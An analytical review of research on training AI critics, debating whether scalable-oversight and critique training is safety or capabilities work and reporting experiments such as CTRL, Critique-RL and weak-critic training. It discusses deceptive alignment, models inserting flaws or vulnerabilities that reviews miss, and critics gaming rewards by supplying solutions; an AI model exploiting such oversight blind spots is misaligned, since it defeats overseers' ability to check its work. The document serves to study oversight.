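Whichever explanation is right, training a model to judge solutions can make it better at solving problems. Safety researchers use the term "capabilities externality" for an increase in general AI ability that results from safety work. People who worry about these externalities expect AI to become dangerous once it is capable enough, so they think faster progress leaves less time to learn how to control it.

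Researchers disagree about how much the gains in mathematical and coding ability should count against work on critics. Some regard this work as safety research with a useful by-product, while others regard it as capabilities research labelled as safety. Still others think "safety" and "capabilities" are poor labels for research. Most of these arguments predate the critique training experiments and concern RLHF or scalable oversight in general, so the experiments can test some of their assumptions.

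### People will need help judging AI

The safety case for critic research starts from the limits of human judgment. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the RLHF work he had done at OpenAI. He thinks the simplest plausible ways of aligning AI (making it do what people want) rely on people to evaluate a model's behavior, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If those evaluations become unreliable as tasks get harder, training will reward whatever looks good. OpenAI built CriticGPT to keep human evaluations reliable for longer as tasks get harder.

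This plan works only if checking stays easier than producing. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike, who helped lead the OpenAI team behind CriticGPT, claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is easier to check than to produce. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* offers some evidence that even imperfect help is useful. People who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable chatbot did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it.

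Christiano also expects safety research to speed up AI only slightly. Safety researchers are a small share of the people working on AI, they aren't trying to speed it up, and each extra person working at the same time adds less. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had put him among the 100 people who accelerated AI the most, though not the top 10, and had perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

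A commenter thought this was far too low. The commenter argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that fine-tuning on good conversations would have worked about as well. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become.

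That exchange depended on what would have happened without RLHF, which nobody can observe. Critique training is easier to assess, at least inside an experiment, because researchers can compare it with the training it replaces. In Critique-Coder, replacing a fifth of the problem-solving practice with critique items raised scores by less than 2 points.

#### Better models instead of bigger ones

Another defense compares critics with the usual way of making AI more capable, which is to build a larger model. A commenter made this argument in response to *Quick thoughts on “scalable oversight” / “super-human feedback” research*, an essay by the AI researcher David Krueger that takes the opposite view. The commenter thought the main danger was building ever smarter systems, and that this defense was even stronger for anyone mostly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well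 during training while pursuing other goals. To the commenter, training bigger models seemed by far the largest risk factor, and making a model of fixed size more useful seemed a very plausible way to reduce the risk of deceptive alignment.

Critique training fits this description because it doesn't change the number of parameters in a model. If it mostly brings out existing ability, as the results with Qwen models suggest, anyone could have drawn that ability out. The commenter thought a world full of powerful but lightly trained models would be unstable because anyone who fine-tuned one could cause a catastrophe. Christiano made the related argument that holding RLHF back would lead people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then speed up abruptly when they found out what it could do.

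This defense assumes that model size stays fixed, and it may not. A company that earns more from its models can afford to train larger ones, and the commenter agreed that faster scaling was probably harmful. Critique training reduces the risk only if developers use it instead of some of the scaling they would otherwise do, and experiments on small open models can't show whether they will.

Christiano didn't count every improvement to RLHF as alignment work. Among the projects he favored was training AI to give more correct answers where people can't easily judge the results and no other feedback is available. The critique training experiments were almost entirely in mathematics and programming, where answer keys and test cases provide that feedback. By his standard, they are safety research only to the extent that the skill they train carries over to tasks without an answer key.

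### Safety methods that also improve performance

Some safety methods make a model perform worse. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and they worry that companies under pressure to release the most capable model will reject those methods. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., OpenAI, 2023) suggests that the tax could be negative, meaning that a safety method could improve performance. The paper compares outcome supervision of mathematical reasoning, which rewards a correct final answer, with process supervision, which gives feedback on each step.

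Lightman and colleagues considered process supervision safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. Outcome supervision can reward any reasoning that produces the right result, and in the worst case a model learns to exploit this. Process supervision also performed better in their tests. They hoped developers would adopt it for its performance and gain the safety benefits too, though they did not know whether the result would extend beyond mathematics.

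The argument applies to critics too. If training a model to critique also makes it better at programming, a company has a reason to train critics even if it cares little about oversight.

Other alignment researchers later turned this into a general strategy. They argued that commercial pressure to build more capable AI is too strong to resist, so the most valuable safety technique would be one that every developer had to adopt to stay competitive. They gave RLHF as an early, imperfect example because it made models both less toxic and more useful. They also cited OpenAI's reasoning model o1 as evidence for process supervision, although one reader pointed out that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using that method.

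Several readers thought the idea of a negative tax depended on a flattering comparison. RLHF makes a model more useful than its base model, but the model might become even more useful if raters rewarded helpfulness and ignored harm. The safety part of the training would then reduce its usefulness, and the larger gain from RLHF as a whole would hide that loss.

Critics of code raise the same difficulty. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative* discusses a person reviewing an AI-written code change, who has to rate its quality and decide whether it is actively harmful, for example because it adds a vulnerability. A company that wants better code will pay for a critic that finds ordinary bugs. Training the critic to find deliberate sabotage might not improve the scores the company uses to sell its product, so this training could still carry an alignment tax.

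Another reader argued that the money a company spends on a safety method is still a tax if the company knows a cheaper way to gain the same ability. Critique-Coder does fairly well by this measure because it beat solving-only training on the same problems. Self-verification training does less well because judging adds computation to every step.

A third objection was about what the tax measures. Safety work might make AI more useful on average while a safe version of very advanced AI remained harder to build than a dangerous one. Good scores for today's critics would then be little reassurance about the systems that most worry safety researchers.

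The strategy also assumes that the popular method makes AI safer. One reader thought RLHF made AI less safe by hiding failures, in which case its commercial success spreads the problem. For CFT, the evidence so far is mostly about performance. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their CFT model helped people supervise anything, and the model was unreliable at reviewing even its own answers.

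### The case that oversight is capabilities work

Krueger's objection doesn't depend on whether critique training improves mathematics scores. Advocates of scalable oversight often motivate it with the example of an AI chief executive, whose decisions would be too complex for people to assess. Krueger thinks nobody should aim to build one. He would rather make AI reliable at simpler tasks that people can judge by themselves or with conventional tools, and build broad agreement against anything more ambitious. He wrote that from this point of view, scalable oversight looks "mostly like capabilities research", because it helps AI take on work it shouldn't be given.

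Some people who work in the field describe it in ways that support him. The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents scalable oversight as one way to fully elicit what a model can do on tasks that people can no longer judge well, something a company trying to sell a more capable model would also want.

Krueger did see one clear safety use for AI assistance, on tasks that people already feel able to judge. A developer could have people judge a system with and without a critic's help, and release it only if they found it safe in both cases. The critic could then block a release but never approve one by itself. He called this "robustness amplification".

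Krueger later added that he worried less about capabilities than about the safety argument being circular. People trust a new system because an earlier one helped them check it, and they trust the earlier one for the same reason. The chain needs a first assistant that is known to be safe on other grounds, and Krueger thinks nobody has built one yet. Such a chain could fail if, as Trębacz warns, a model learns to write flaws that its own review misses.

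The circularity problem and the capabilities externality need different evidence. Showing that training critics leaves solving ability unchanged would rule out the externality, but it would not show that the assistant is trustworthy. Even a trustworthy assistant could greatly speed up AI development.

One commenter replied that Krueger's own program would advance capabilities too. Krueger had said that getting AI to do simple tasks safely would probably require it to learn from fewer examples, which any AI company would welcome. The commenter considered some capabilities progress a downside of safety research that researchers should plan for. Someone replying in the thread largely agreed, but held that the norm should still be to do less ambitious things properly rather than attempt the most ambitious thing and then look for ways to make it safe.

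#### If companies would do it anyway

Another commenter in the thread doubted that safety researchers were needed here. They argued that once models approach human ability, companies' products will stop improving without training signals better than people can provide, so profit alone would make developing those signals a top priority. The commenter wanted safety researchers to leave the general problem to companies and work on supervision related to human values, such as judging people's wellbeing.

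The history of critique training fits this forecast fairly well. Wang, Yue and Chen presented critique fine-tuning as a better way to teach mathematical reasoning, and made an argument about how students learn. Researchers can evidently come to critique training by trying to raise scores.

Supporters of critic research use the same forecast to reach the opposite conclusion. If someone else would soon have done the work, doing it now adds little to AI capabilities. Christiano defended RLHF partly on these grounds. A commenter replied that either others would have developed RLHF anyway, so Christiano's work made little difference, good or bad, or they wouldn't have, and he was responsible for the harm from advancing capabilities.

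One way to resolve the dilemma is to consider timing. Christiano wanted a working version of RLHF early because it would reveal how the method fails in practice and let researchers build more advanced oversight on top of it. Having a method early can help safety researchers even if companies would have developed it later anyway. But companies also get the method sooner, so the net value depends on who makes more use of the extra time.

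Critics of safety research that deliberately improves AI reasoning say its supporters sometimes make three claims that are hard to believe together: the research will make quick progress, it overlaps with capabilities, and companies have already made all the easy capabilities gains. One critique training run greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in 8 processor hours, so some easy gains apparently remained in small models in 2025. This result doesn't show whether the leading companies had already found such gains in their own models.

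### Whether safety gains can make up for lost time

People often defend research that advances both alignment and capabilities by saying that it helps alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, thinks most such research does more harm than good, because some alignment work takes a long time however many people work on it.

He illustrated this with an invented example in which alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research:

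- 900 person-years divide into pieces that each take 5 years, so 180 people could finish them in 5 years.
- 100 person-years consist of four problems that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before.

If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to solve problems that need 25 years. Research that completes all 900 parallel person-years of alignment work but brings dangerous AI forward by 2 years leaves only 24 years for those problems, so the project still fails.

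Soares thinks work close to the observed behavior of current models is easy to do in parallel, while work on new theories and concepts is much harder to hurry. Critic research is mostly the first kind, since many teams can train models on different mixtures of critiques at the same time, as the variety of experiments since 2025 shows. On his account, critic research would therefore use up time needed for theoretical work, which is scarcer, to gain more of the work that is easy to do in parallel.

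The size of the acceleration also matters. The example leaves one year to spare, so a single contribution that shortens that margin by a few days does no damage, but about 120 contributions of 3 days each would use up the year. Christiano's estimate for his own work is therefore less reassuring when a whole field reasons the same way.

Their deeper disagreement is about when useful safety research happens. Christiano expects the great majority of effective work to come when researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, because they can then observe the real failures. Soares expects that stage to last only a handful of years, which he thinks is too short for the concepts to mature. Bringing such systems forward slightly would therefore do little harm on Christiano's view, but on Soares's it would shorten the period that matters most for safety research.

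Soares did not oppose all safety research that might advance capabilities. He favored theoretical work more, partly because theorists are less likely to publish record-breaking results on capability benchmarks. Critique training papers usually report results on such benchmarks. One reader of his argument cautioned that the benefits of safety research mostly lie in the future, so researchers on any side can easily convince themselves that their existing work is good on balance.

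### Measuring safety separately from ability

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) (not the Ren group that studied imitation training) tried to settle such arguments with data. They wanted to know which safety benchmarks a company could improve simply by building a more capable model. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting improvements in general ability as progress on safety.

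Their method had three steps:

1. They collected scores for 27 base models and 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including MATH and GSM8K, and put every test on a common scale.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most. If *B* is the table of scores and PC₁ is the list of weights, the capabilities score of model *i* is (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
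3. They calculated the Spearman correlation between the capabilities scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. This statistic compares rankings. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in ability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on a safety benchmark. Two models are each one place out, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × (1² + 1²) / (5 × 24) = 0.9, or 90%.

For comparison, tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues counted any correlation under 40% as low. The table gives some of their results for chat models. In it, a higher benchmark score always means safer behavior.

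| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages, for oversight experiments | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for oversight experiments | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking behavior in text games | −49.9% |
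| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

Scores on both benchmarks for scalable oversight correlate more strongly with ability than scores on different ability tests typically correlate with each other. Ren and colleagues concluded that many oversight methods are repackaged ways of improving general capabilities. They complained that people increasingly used "scalable oversight" to mean feedback on reasoning steps and better mathematics scores. Lightman and colleagues had welcomed the same combination as a negative alignment tax.

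The correlations are a good reason not to report GPQA scores as safety progress, but they do not show that a critic fails to help people. GPQA and QuALITY are sets of hard questions, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly, which naturally rises with ability. In Anthropic's oversight experiment, which used such questions, the result that mattered was how much better people did with the chatbot than they or the chatbot did alone. A model's unaided score on the same questions can't measure that.

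Readers also questioned the use of correlations across models. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the paper for an online forum, where a reader called shash42 objected that the method describes the history of AI more than it describes a benchmark. Newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so the two could rise together without either causing the other. The choice of models could also raise or lower the result. Adamk, one of the co-authors, agreed that the correlations do not establish causation and might not persist in future models, but defended them as a starting point for predicting which safety problems will remain as AI improves.

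*Safetywashing* gives an example of how comparisons across models can differ from comparisons within one. The Brier score measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. Across chat models, it had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it was nearly useless as a separate measure of whether models know their own limits. But Ren and colleagues acknowledged that the score may isolate that property when researchers compare different techniques on a single model. A test of critics could likewise track ability across models and still detect a real improvement in oversight when the solver stays fixed.

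#### A test for individual methods

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had proposed a more suitable test for a particular technique. Commenting as Dan H, he wrote that if work on a problem improves safety, researchers should check whether it also improves something that indicates general ability. The claim that the work favors safety has reasonable support if the improvement is mostly limited to safety, but a gain in general ability counts against it. His favorable examples included research on trojans, which are hidden triggers for bad behavior. He didn't see this research making models better at coding.

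Critique training makes models better at coding, and in Critique-Coder it improved performance on logic puzzles even more. By Hendrycks's test, this is evidence against calling it safety research, and it is stronger than a correlation because the researchers changed the training and measured the result. The test also requires a safety measurement, but few papers on critique training include one. There is evidence that CriticGPT helped people find bugs, which bears on safety, but no measurement of whether the training made it a better programmer.

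According to adamk and colleagues, safety researchers should concentrate on problems that don't shrink as models become more capable, because the ones that do will mostly go away without safety work. By that reasoning, the safety case for building critics is weaker if critics improve automatically with general ability. Some evidence suggests that they don't improve in every respect. Saunders and colleagues found that, on summaries, the gap between detecting flaws and explaining them was about as wide in large models as in small ones. Closing that gap would help people supervise AI, and larger models alone had not closed it as of 2022.

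### Labels for research and labels for models

Richard Ngo, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks much of this argument misapplies the terms "aligned" and "capable". They are useful for describing an AI system, because a system can be very good at many tasks while pursuing the wrong goals, but they are much less useful for classifying research.

Critic research is hard to classify partly because research has effects nobody can foresee. Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led him to principles that cover all life, and Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be just as widely useful. As one example, he cited the finding that critics caught hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. He expects oversight methods, which catch misbehavior, to also become important for producing good training data, because people will find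 it increasingly hard to label AI outputs correctly without help.

Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Somebody who thinks alignment is extremely hard may consider most current safety research useless or harmful, while somebody more optimistic welcomes it. Ngo argued that most work in machine learning is neither safety nor capabilities research but what he called applications research, which improves performance in a narrow area and is unlikely to generalise far.

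Ngo instead proposed judging research by two features that don't require a forecast of its impact. The first is how much it focuses on the worst a model might do rather than its average performance. Ordinary development neglects rare failures, much as software engineering neglects security unless a team makes it a priority. The second is whether the research aims to understand models, especially their internal workings. Ngo compared most machine learning researchers to the behaviorist psychologists of the 1950s, who studied what animals did and refused to speculate about their minds.

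| | Average case | Intermediate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Robustness to attacks |
| Science of behavior | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Interpretability based on concepts | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

(Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model. AI control aims to prevent harm even from a model that tries to cause it, and agent foundations is the theory of systems that pursue goals.)

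Ngo defines capabilities research as work near the top left and alignment research as work near the bottom right. Scalable oversight is in the exact center, which partly explains why people argue about it.

His scheme separates projects that are all called critic research. Critique fine-tuning is close to the top left, since it is a training recipe that its inventors judged by average test scores. CriticGPT is further to the right, because contractors planted subtle bugs that an existing critic had missed. Phan and colleagues' search for a critique direction belongs lower down, with the study of cognition. A critic meant to catch sabotage by a model that knew about the critic would be furthest right.

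Ngo admitted that placing each field in the table was subjective. The scheme also classifies projects by the kind of work they involve and doesn't measure how much they speed up AI. For example, Phan and colleagues studied the inside of a model, and their result also provided a way to steer it toward somewhat better answers. A laboratory deciding whether to publish still has to estimate the effects, even if that is hard. Ngo's definitions are more helpful for choosing a research project than for deciding what to do with the results.

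### Three factual questions behind the dispute

Part of the disagreement is over forecasts that experiments on small models can't test, such as how much uninterrupted time alignment research needs. But the three views also depend on facts about critics that researchers can investigate.

The answer depends partly on whether critiquing itself causes the gain in problem solving. If the gain comes from correct working in the teacher's critiques, or from latent ability that almost any suitable training would bring out, then critic research contributes little to capabilities, and the externality comes from fine-tuning in general. If learning to find faults makes a model a better solver, Hendrycks's test counts more heavily against calling the work safety research. Supporters of a negative alignment tax would welcome that finding because it would give companies a reason to train critics.

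It also matters whether developers can get the oversight ability without the improvement in solving. A critic that helped people find errors without improving any solver would avoid the externality, and Soares would have less reason to object to it. Krueger would still object if people used it to delegate tasks to AI that they couldn't judge. Supporters of a negative tax might be disappointed if the two were separable, since a company could then take the improvement in solving and skip the oversight.

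Finally, the case for publishing a method depends on whether it changes what other developers can do. If they already use something similar, or would find it within months, a paper adds little to their capabilities, and its benefit to safety researchers can easily outweigh that. If they would otherwise have missed it, Soares's worry about lost time applies in full. Critique training takes few resources, so a published method is easy to copy, but several groups would probably also have found it by themselves.

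## Can better critics be had without better solvers?

The safety case for critique training depends on it producing good critics, and would be stronger if developers could get them without also getting better solvers. Most experiments so far measured how well models solve problems, but several teams also tested how well their models judge solutions.

### How well the trained models judge

Wang and colleagues' CFT model scored slightly lower when it reviewed each answer and tried again than when it simply answered. This is a worse result than it looks, because even a mediocre reviewer should help. The published prompt for a new attempt contains only the problem, so the review apparently matters only through its verdict. Suppose an attempt at some problem is correct with probability *p*, and the model approves correct attempts with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*. If it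 keeps trying until it approves an attempt, the final answer is correct with probability

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*),

which is higher than *p* whenever *a* is higher than *b*. A model that is right 60% of the time, approves 80% of its correct answers and also approves half of its wrong ones would rise to 71%.

The CFT model got no such benefit. At a temperature of 0.6, where its attempts vary enough for the choice between them to matter, it scored 75.2 on MATH without review and 74.6 with it, and 34.1 and 34.6 on Minerva-Math. Its verdicts seem to have been almost useless on problems that it solves only some of the time.

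Ruan and colleagues gave Critique-Coder's 4B model a more generous test. For each LiveCodeBench problem, the model wrote 10 programs and then 64 critiques of each. The researchers submitted the program with the most favorable verdicts, but the score did not improve.

Repeated voting cancels random errors. If each verdict were right 60% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of 64 would be right about 93% of the time. The lack of any improvement suggests that the critiques mostly shared the same errors.

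Ruan and colleagues' explanation is that critique training improves checking during reasoning, which a model can't do when it sees only a finished program. In support, Critique-Coder's score rose from 59.0 to 62.0 when they made it reason longer before answering. But the critique items trained the model specifically to judge finished programs. Those programs came from a different model, so Critique-Coder may have learned to spot another model's bugs but not its own.

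Chen and colleagues got a better result by training models on the models' own solutions. They tested whether adding the 1.5B model's own verdicts could improve on a majority vote among its 32 attempts at each problem. The table shows averages across four mathematics tests.

| 1.5B model | Vote only | Vote and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 23.1 | 22.2 |
| Trained on solving | 23.4 | 22.6 |
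| Trained on verdicts | 25.1 | 26.6 |

Judging its own answers helped only the model trained on verdicts. The gain was small, and more than half of it came from a single question on AIME25.

### Why training solvers isn't enough

Overseers mostly need to judge work by other models. When Chen and colleagues' models judged a different model's solutions, verdict training improved the 1.5B model's judging far more than the 7B model's. Training on solving barely changed the 1.5B model's judging, made the 3B model's worse and improved the 7B model's.

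Results from the two smaller models suggest that better solvers don't automatically become better judges, so oversight may not keep pace with ability unless critics are trained deliberately. The 7B results give less support for training critics, because practice at solving improved the model's judging almost as much as practice at judging did. If larger models follow the same pattern, general progress will bring much of the benefit of critic training.

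Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, report contrary evidence from another 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it to solve hard mathematics problems until it stopped improving, which made it only marginally better at checking its own solutions. Training it specifically as a critic then helped substantially.

Developers can train a better solver without getting a much better judge, but when the same model does both jobs, training it to judge tends to improve its solving too. This asymmetry can be awkward for safety. An obvious remedy is to train a separate model as the critic and leave the solver unchanged.

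### A separate critic for code

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a method called CTRL to train a critic while leaving the solver unchanged. Both models started as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. For each program, the critic writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict, and the solver then revises the program.

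Training had two stages:

1. The model wrote critiques with hints based on the results of running each program. The researchers removed the hints and trained the critic to reproduce the critiques without them.
2. The critic wrote several critiques of each program, and the solver revised the program in response to each one. GRPO rewarded a critique if the revised program passed every test.

For a problem and first program *z*, a critique *c* and a revised program *y*, the second stage maximises the expected value of *R*(*y*), which is 1 if *y* passes and 0 otherwise. The probability of each revision is

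*P*(*y* | *z*) = Σ_c *Q*(*c* | *z*) *π*(*y* | *z*, *c*),

where *Q* is the critic and *π* is the solver. Training can change only *Q*, so it can raise the score only by finding critiques that the solver uses well.

The table shows results on CodeContests as percentages of all problems.

| Feedback to the solver | Solved | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
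| Untrained model's critique | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Raw test results | 8.97 | 2.42 | 1.33 |
| Untrained model's critique, written with test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |
| Critic after stage 1 | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| Critic after stage 2 | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Critic after stage 2, three rounds | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

The trained critic, which can't run the program, helped as much as an untrained model that could see the test results. It also raised the score of GPT-4o, a stronger solver it had never worked with in training, by up to 23.5% in relative terms.

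Breaking correct programs matters more with more rounds. Xie and colleagues illustrated this with a simulation in which 10% of solutions are correct at the start. In each round, a strong critic fixes 30% of wrong solutions and breaks 10% of correct ones, while a weak critic fixes 15% and breaks 30%. If those rates stayed constant, accuracy would settle at 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 75% with the strong critic and 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.30) = 33% with the weak one.

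#### Helpful advice and accurate verdicts

Training improved the advice from CTRL's critic much more than its verdicts. Xie and colleagues measured the verdicts with F1 scores for passing and failing programs. Each score combines the share of such programs the critic identifies with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. The average of the two scores rose from 61.2 to 68.6 in the first stage of training and only to 69.1 in the second. But the second stage produced nearly all of the improvement in the revised programs.

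The critic was also much better at recognising one kind of program than the other, with final scores of 93.2 and 45.0. The paper gives the higher score for passing programs, but that is impossible if only about 8% of the programs passed, as in the main test. The labels are probably swapped. If so, the critic was good at recognising failures, which were common, and poor at recognising the few programs that passed.

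In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found the same split in mathematics. They trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on GSM8K, rewarding it only on the basis of the solver's revised answers. When any correct final answer earned the full reward, the critic became too cautious and encouraged the solver to keep its answers. When fixing a wrong answer earned five times as much as preserving a correct one, the critic became too aggressive and led the solver to change correct answers. Each reward made the critic better at recognising one kind of answer, correct or incorrect, and worse at recognising the other.

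Their solution was to reward correct verdicts first, then helpful revisions, while keeping part of the verdict reward. With Qwen2.5-7B, this produced gains of 9.0% on the types of tasks used in training and 5.7% on others. People who rely on a critic need accurate verdicts as well as useful suggestions, and training for useful suggestions evidently doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts.

### Critics that learn to solve the problem

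Training a separate critic leaves the solver unchanged, but the critic may become a solver itself. Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter critic to advise an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search. During training, they stopped the agent at a random step, had the critic write 16 pieces of advice, and let the agent continue from the same point with each one. The reward depended only on whether the agent eventually succeeded.

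The method worked well on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts from different passages. The agent was a frozen copy of the model the critic was trained from. It succeeded 21.6% of the time alone, 23.3% with an untrained critic and 46.9% with the trained one. The trained critic also raised the success rate of Kimi K3, a much more capable model, from 38.6% to 51.0%.

Results in mathematics were less reassuring. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote out solutions for the solver to copy. The reward favors this because a solver given general advice may still fail, while one that always copies a correct solution succeeds every time.

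Suppose a critic writes four critiques of one attempt, and the solver continues from each critique several times. One critique is a complete correct solution, with an average reward of 1. Two offer good general advice and succeed 60% of the time. The last is a complete but wrong solution, which earns 0. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is 0.357, so GRPO gives the correct solution an advantage of +1.26, the good advice +0.14 and the wrong solution −1.54. Training therefore pushes the critic toward writing correct solutions much harder than toward giving good advice. If the solver always copies the solution in the critique, the critic's objective is the same as the ordinary objective for training a solver.

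Polezhaev and colleagues recommend their method for tasks where the agent still has to gather information, since the critic can't write a complete solution without that information. They caution that tools alone don't stop the critic from supplying the answer. In one search task, the agent had already found a particular paper title, and the critic told it to return that title as its final answer, which was good advice but also gave the agent the answer. Competition programming needs no new information, so CTRL's reward also encourages the critic to supply solutions, though its first stage and a penalty for drifting from the starting model may limit this.

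The main results for both CTRL and the adviser measure how well the critic and solver perform together. To find out whether the critic became better at critiquing without becoming better at solving, researchers would also need to have it solve problems by itself before and after training.

### Using the critic to train the solver

Even a critic that can't solve problems could help a developer build a better solver. Wu and Raghunathan trained a critic and then used it for this purpose.

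A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution often can when it also sees a correct one, because it only has to compare the two. The researchers showed one copy of Qwen3-8B the reference solution and trained the critic, a second copy that didn't see it, to give the same feedback. They also rewarded the critic for correct verdicts. Once trained, the critic doesn't need a reference solution.

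The unchanged solver reached 27.4% on hard mathematics problems with up to 20 rounds of feedback from this critic, compared with 20.6% with an untrained critic. When the researchers supplied the true verdicts, so that only the written feedback could make a difference, the solver still scored 3.2 points higher with the trained critic's feedback than with the untrained critic's.

A trained 4-billion-parameter critic also helped, bringing the 8-billion-parameter solver to 26.4%, almost as high as with a critic of the solver's own size. This is encouraging for oversight, which may depend on weaker but more trusted models checking stronger ones.

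The researchers then took a solver that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it to revise its answers using the critic's feedback. Even its first attempts, made before any feedback, improved. Its score rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest ones. The same amount of further ordinary training produced no gain.

A further comparison suggests that the trained critic deserves only a little of the credit. The table combines both sets of problems.

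| How the solver trained | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| Then with feedback from itself, without critic training | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| Then with feedback from the trained critic | 31.2 | 43.3 |

About four-fifths of the improvement in first attempts appeared without a trained critic, so the solver seems to have learned mostly from practising revision. The better critic mattered more when its feedback was also available during the test. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can use a critic to improve a solver that has plateaued, but could get most of the improvement without a trained one.

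### Weak critics for strong models

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, explicitly present the same kind of training as scalable oversight. They argue that a weak supervisor who can't solve a problem or judge an answer may still be able to point out a missing condition or a case that needs checking. The stronger model can then use its own knowledge to act on the comment.

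They first tested this without any training. The strong model, Phi-4, has 14 billion parameters, and the critic, Phi-4-mini, has 3.8 billion. Phi-4 answered each question, received a critique and revised its answer. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of 16 final answers was correct. For the last row, when the researchers could find a critique that had earlier led Phi-4 to change a correct answer to a wrong one, they reused it.

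| | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique or revision | 83.8 | 77.8 |
| Weak model's critiques | 90.4 | 90.8 |
| A harmful critique | 83.3 | 88.0 |

On GPQA's science questions, the results depended on the quality of the critique. On IFEval's instruction-following tasks, scores rose by 10 points even when the critiques were harmful. Much of the benefit there probably came from having a second try, and having Phi-4 revise its answers without any critique would have shown how much.

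Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to behave as if they had received the critiques. In each round:

1. The strong model answers each question 8 times, and the weak model critiques every answer.
2. The strong model revises its answers. The researchers keep a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique is relevant and useful.
3. They train the strong model, without the critique, to match the word probabilities it produces when it can see the critique.

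For a question *x*, an answer *y* and a critique *f*, the last step minimises

Σₜ KL( *π*(· | *x*, *y*₍<t₎) ‖ *π*(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₍<t₎) ),

where KL measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and *y*₍<t₎ is the answer up to token *t*. The researchers hold the distribution with the critique fixed, so only the one without it moves.

Training raised Phi-4's average score on IFEval from 61.6 to 68.7. The experiment on science questions used Qwen3-4B-Base as the strong model and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the critic, with 129 questions for training and 121 for testing. The score rose from 38.2 to a peak of 42.7, then fell to 39.3 by the last round. The peak is the best of ten results on the same test questions, so it probably overstates the improvement. The final gain of about 1 point is about one more correct answer out of 121.

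The method also requires a reliable way to check answers, even though its motivation is scalable oversight, which is for tasks where nobody can reliably tell whether an answer is right. The researchers decide which critiques to keep by checking whether the revised answer is correct, which they can do because GPQA has an answer key and IFEval's instructions can be checked automatically. Without such a check, the harmful critiques would stay in the training data.

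Jin and colleagues judge the method by whether the strong model scores higher on benchmarks, including one that tests scientific reasoning. By that measure, successful oversight and a more capable solver are the same result. This is a clear example of what Krueger meant when he compared scalable oversight to capabilities research.

### Hidden faults and human readers

The critics in these experiments looked for ordinary mistakes or mistakes that another model had inserted. None of the experiments tested whether a critic could find a fault designed to escape detection, such as a vulnerability that a model deliberately adds to a program.

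The training rewards could discourage a critic from reporting a hidden vulnerability. A program with such a vulnerability can pass every test, and Critique-Coder's training would then label it correct and reward the critic for approving it. CTRL would give full reward to a critique that left the vulnerability in place, as long as the revised program still passed. Rewards based only on the final answer have the same weakness in mathematics, because a solution can reach the right answer through invalid reasoning. Wu and Raghunathan's critic learns from feedback based on a full comparison with a reference solution, which should help with invalid reasoning, but reference solutions exist only for problems that somebody has already solved.

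The critiques in these tests also went only to another model or to a program that counted verdicts, never to a person. Advice that helps a model may do little for a human supervisor. For example, if the critic writes out a complete solution, a solver model can copy it, but a person who couldn't check the first solution would then have a second one to check.

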